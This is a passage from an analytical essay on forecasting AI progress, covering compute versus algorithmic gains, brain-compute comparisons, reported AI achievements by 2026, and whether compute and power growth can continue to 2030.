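*Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes 60 to 95 percent of recent performance gains to greater compute and only 5 to 40 percent to better algorithms. It calculates these shares using Shapley values, which average how much each factor adds over every possible order of introducing them. This method is needed because the two factors multiply, so neither has a fixed share. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest algorithmic gains also require scale, compute accounts for even more of the improvement. The Llama and Qwen models also became more able with hardly any change in method, which supports the same conclusion.

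Some forecasters make the stronger claim that networks reach brain-like ability when they receive brain-like amounts of compute. They multiply a brain's speed by the time it spends learning and compare the result with a network's training compute. On one set of estimates, a honeybee's brain performs about 10^17 operations as it learns, a raven's 2 × 10^22 and a person's 10^25. Training the image classifier AlexNet took 5 × 10^17 operations, and training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23, close to the estimate of 10^24 for the parts of the human brain that handle language. Ranking the brains and networks by compute also gives a believable ranking of their abilities. On this argument, AI would become as capable as people between 2026 and 2032.

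That agreement depends on judgement. No test compares a honeybee with an image classifier, so the forecaster decides which animal each program resembles. The estimates for brains are uncertain by at least a factor of ten. GPT-4.5 was trained with more than ten times the compute estimated for a person, yet it was not even the best model of its time at coding. Supporters can reasonably answer that researchers need to use that much compute routinely before they find the right methods, but this leaves open how long finding them will take.

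Hardware can be fast enough to train a model years before the model exists. When the supercomputer Summit took first place in 2018, it had a 16-bit peak of 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 40 percent of that speed, the typical rate that Pilz and colleagues assume for AI training, it could have trained GPT-3 in about three days and GPT-4 in eight or nine months, if the work had divided up well among its processors. OpenAI released these models in 2020 and 2023. In 2018 the Transformer was only a year old, Kaplan's scaling laws were not published until 2020, and few people had reason to think that predicting text would lead to general abilities.

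Moravec's argument about expensive machines explains part of the delay. No national laboratory would have given a speculative project its best computer for eight months, and developers also needed to run many smaller experiments to find out what worked, which they could do only when a lot of computing power became affordable. For those experiments, the total hardware available to AI researchers mattered more than the speed of the fastest machine. Nobody could have used the speed record to predict when researchers would find a method that kept improving with scale, but once they had one, compute predicted further progress fairly well.

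### What the systems can do now

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, list what AI systems had achieved by 2026. OpenAI reported a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. These equations describe fluid flow, including turbulence, which Simon said in 2004 scientists couldn't yet model. OpenAI also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. AI converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

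Few people could do any of these things, and probably nobody could do all of them. The evidence for some is unusually good because many of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer program can check. Others are less certain. For example, Genewein and colleagues list only candidate refutations of a well-known conjecture about the difficulty of computing problems. They also note that the most impressive results still take a great deal of money and compute.

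There is less evidence that machines can do the whole range of cognitive tasks. GPT-5's results on the cognition scale showed large gaps, though newer models may have narrowed them. All the achievements on the list concern mathematics, software or scientific analysis, where a system can often check its own work. None requires hand-eye coordination or social skill, which Moravec expected to be among the last abilities machines would master. Genewein and colleagues exclude progress in general robotics from their forecasts.

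Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink long timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own. The converted program comes close to meeting this test. But a system that translates an existing program can check its work against the original at every step, which makes the job easier than designing something new.

Forecasters still disagree by decades. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level systems within one to four years, according to Sarma and colleagues, while prediction markets and models based on compute give central dates in the 2030s. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047, which was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey one year before. Such a large shift suggests that the researchers had no firm basis for either date. Rewording the same definition can move the answers by another 10 to 15 years.

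Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. All the main forecasting methods have moved towards earlier dates, which is some evidence that AI has progressed faster than people expected. The evidence would be stronger if the forecasters worked independently, but they watch the same systems and read one another's predictions.

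### Can the growth continue to 2030?

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030, when the leading machine would run at 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, use two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. To reach that speed from Colossus 2's, performance would have to grow by a factor of about 2.1 a year, which is slower than the recent trend.

Chip supply looks manageable. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the industry could make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so the machine would take between 1 and 27 percent of that year's output. A share near 27 percent would worsen the component shortage that ITPro reports. Funding the machine is also conceivable. Buildings and cooling would add about $90 billion to the hardware cost, but in 2025 Amazon's cloud division alone planned to spend more than $100 billion on AI infrastructure in a year,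 and OpenAI announced that it would spend up to $500 billion over four years on its Stargate project. Companies will keep spending at this rate only if AI earns enough to justify it.

Electricity is the most likely constraint. The trend requires 9 gigawatts in 2030, which is roughly the output of nine nuclear reactors and far more than any industrial site uses. For the next two years, construction plans give a better forecast than a trend line. Epoch AI used such plans in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* to predict that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026, and the site now has 1.475 million. Epoch AI expects no much larger site before the second half of 2027. The largest project in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin. In 2028 it should have 2,263 megawatts for computing equipment, or about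 2.7 gigawatts with cooling, which is slightly more than the trend requires for that year. Power would then have to more than triple in two years to reach 9 gigawatts.

Companies can avoid part of the problem by training one model at several sites, as Google reportedly did with Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. A limit on the power of one site would then restrict the largest training run less than the largest machine. Training time is harder to extend. If runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, the largest will last 16 months in 2030. By then it would often be better to start later with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.0 times a year instead of 4.2, even if machine performance stayed on trend.

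Whitfill and colleagues calculated how such a slowdown would affect ability. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas get harder to find. After a short adjustment, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the total, then:

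growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of total compute

If compute takes twice as long to double, so does the time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon measured by METR doubled about every seven months. If that pace continued, AI would complete half of all one-month tasks in 2029. Whitfill and colleagues instead used OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028, and estimated 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the same slowdown would delay one-month tasks by seven years. This delay is longer because more of the improvement has to happen after the slowdown begins.

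Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about progress under flat budgets. They estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold, investment 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together increase effective compute about 11-fold. If investment stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3). On a logarithmic scale, that is 62 percent of the old rate, so a seven-month doubling time for the horizon would lengthen to about 11 months. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress would slow along with compute. Total compute would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold, which is 31 percent of the old rate on a logarithmic scale, and the doubling time would lengthen to about 23 months.

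The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support the longer figure, because they suggest that many algorithmic gains need larger models to take effect. But Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits research, and they acknowledge that their model would not hold if AI could speed up AI research without much more hardware. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts substantial automation of that research once horizons reach tens of hours. Growth could then accelerate for a time even with flat budgets. Genewein and colleagues expect any such acceleration to turn into an S-curve eventually, and say nobody knows at what level it would flatten.
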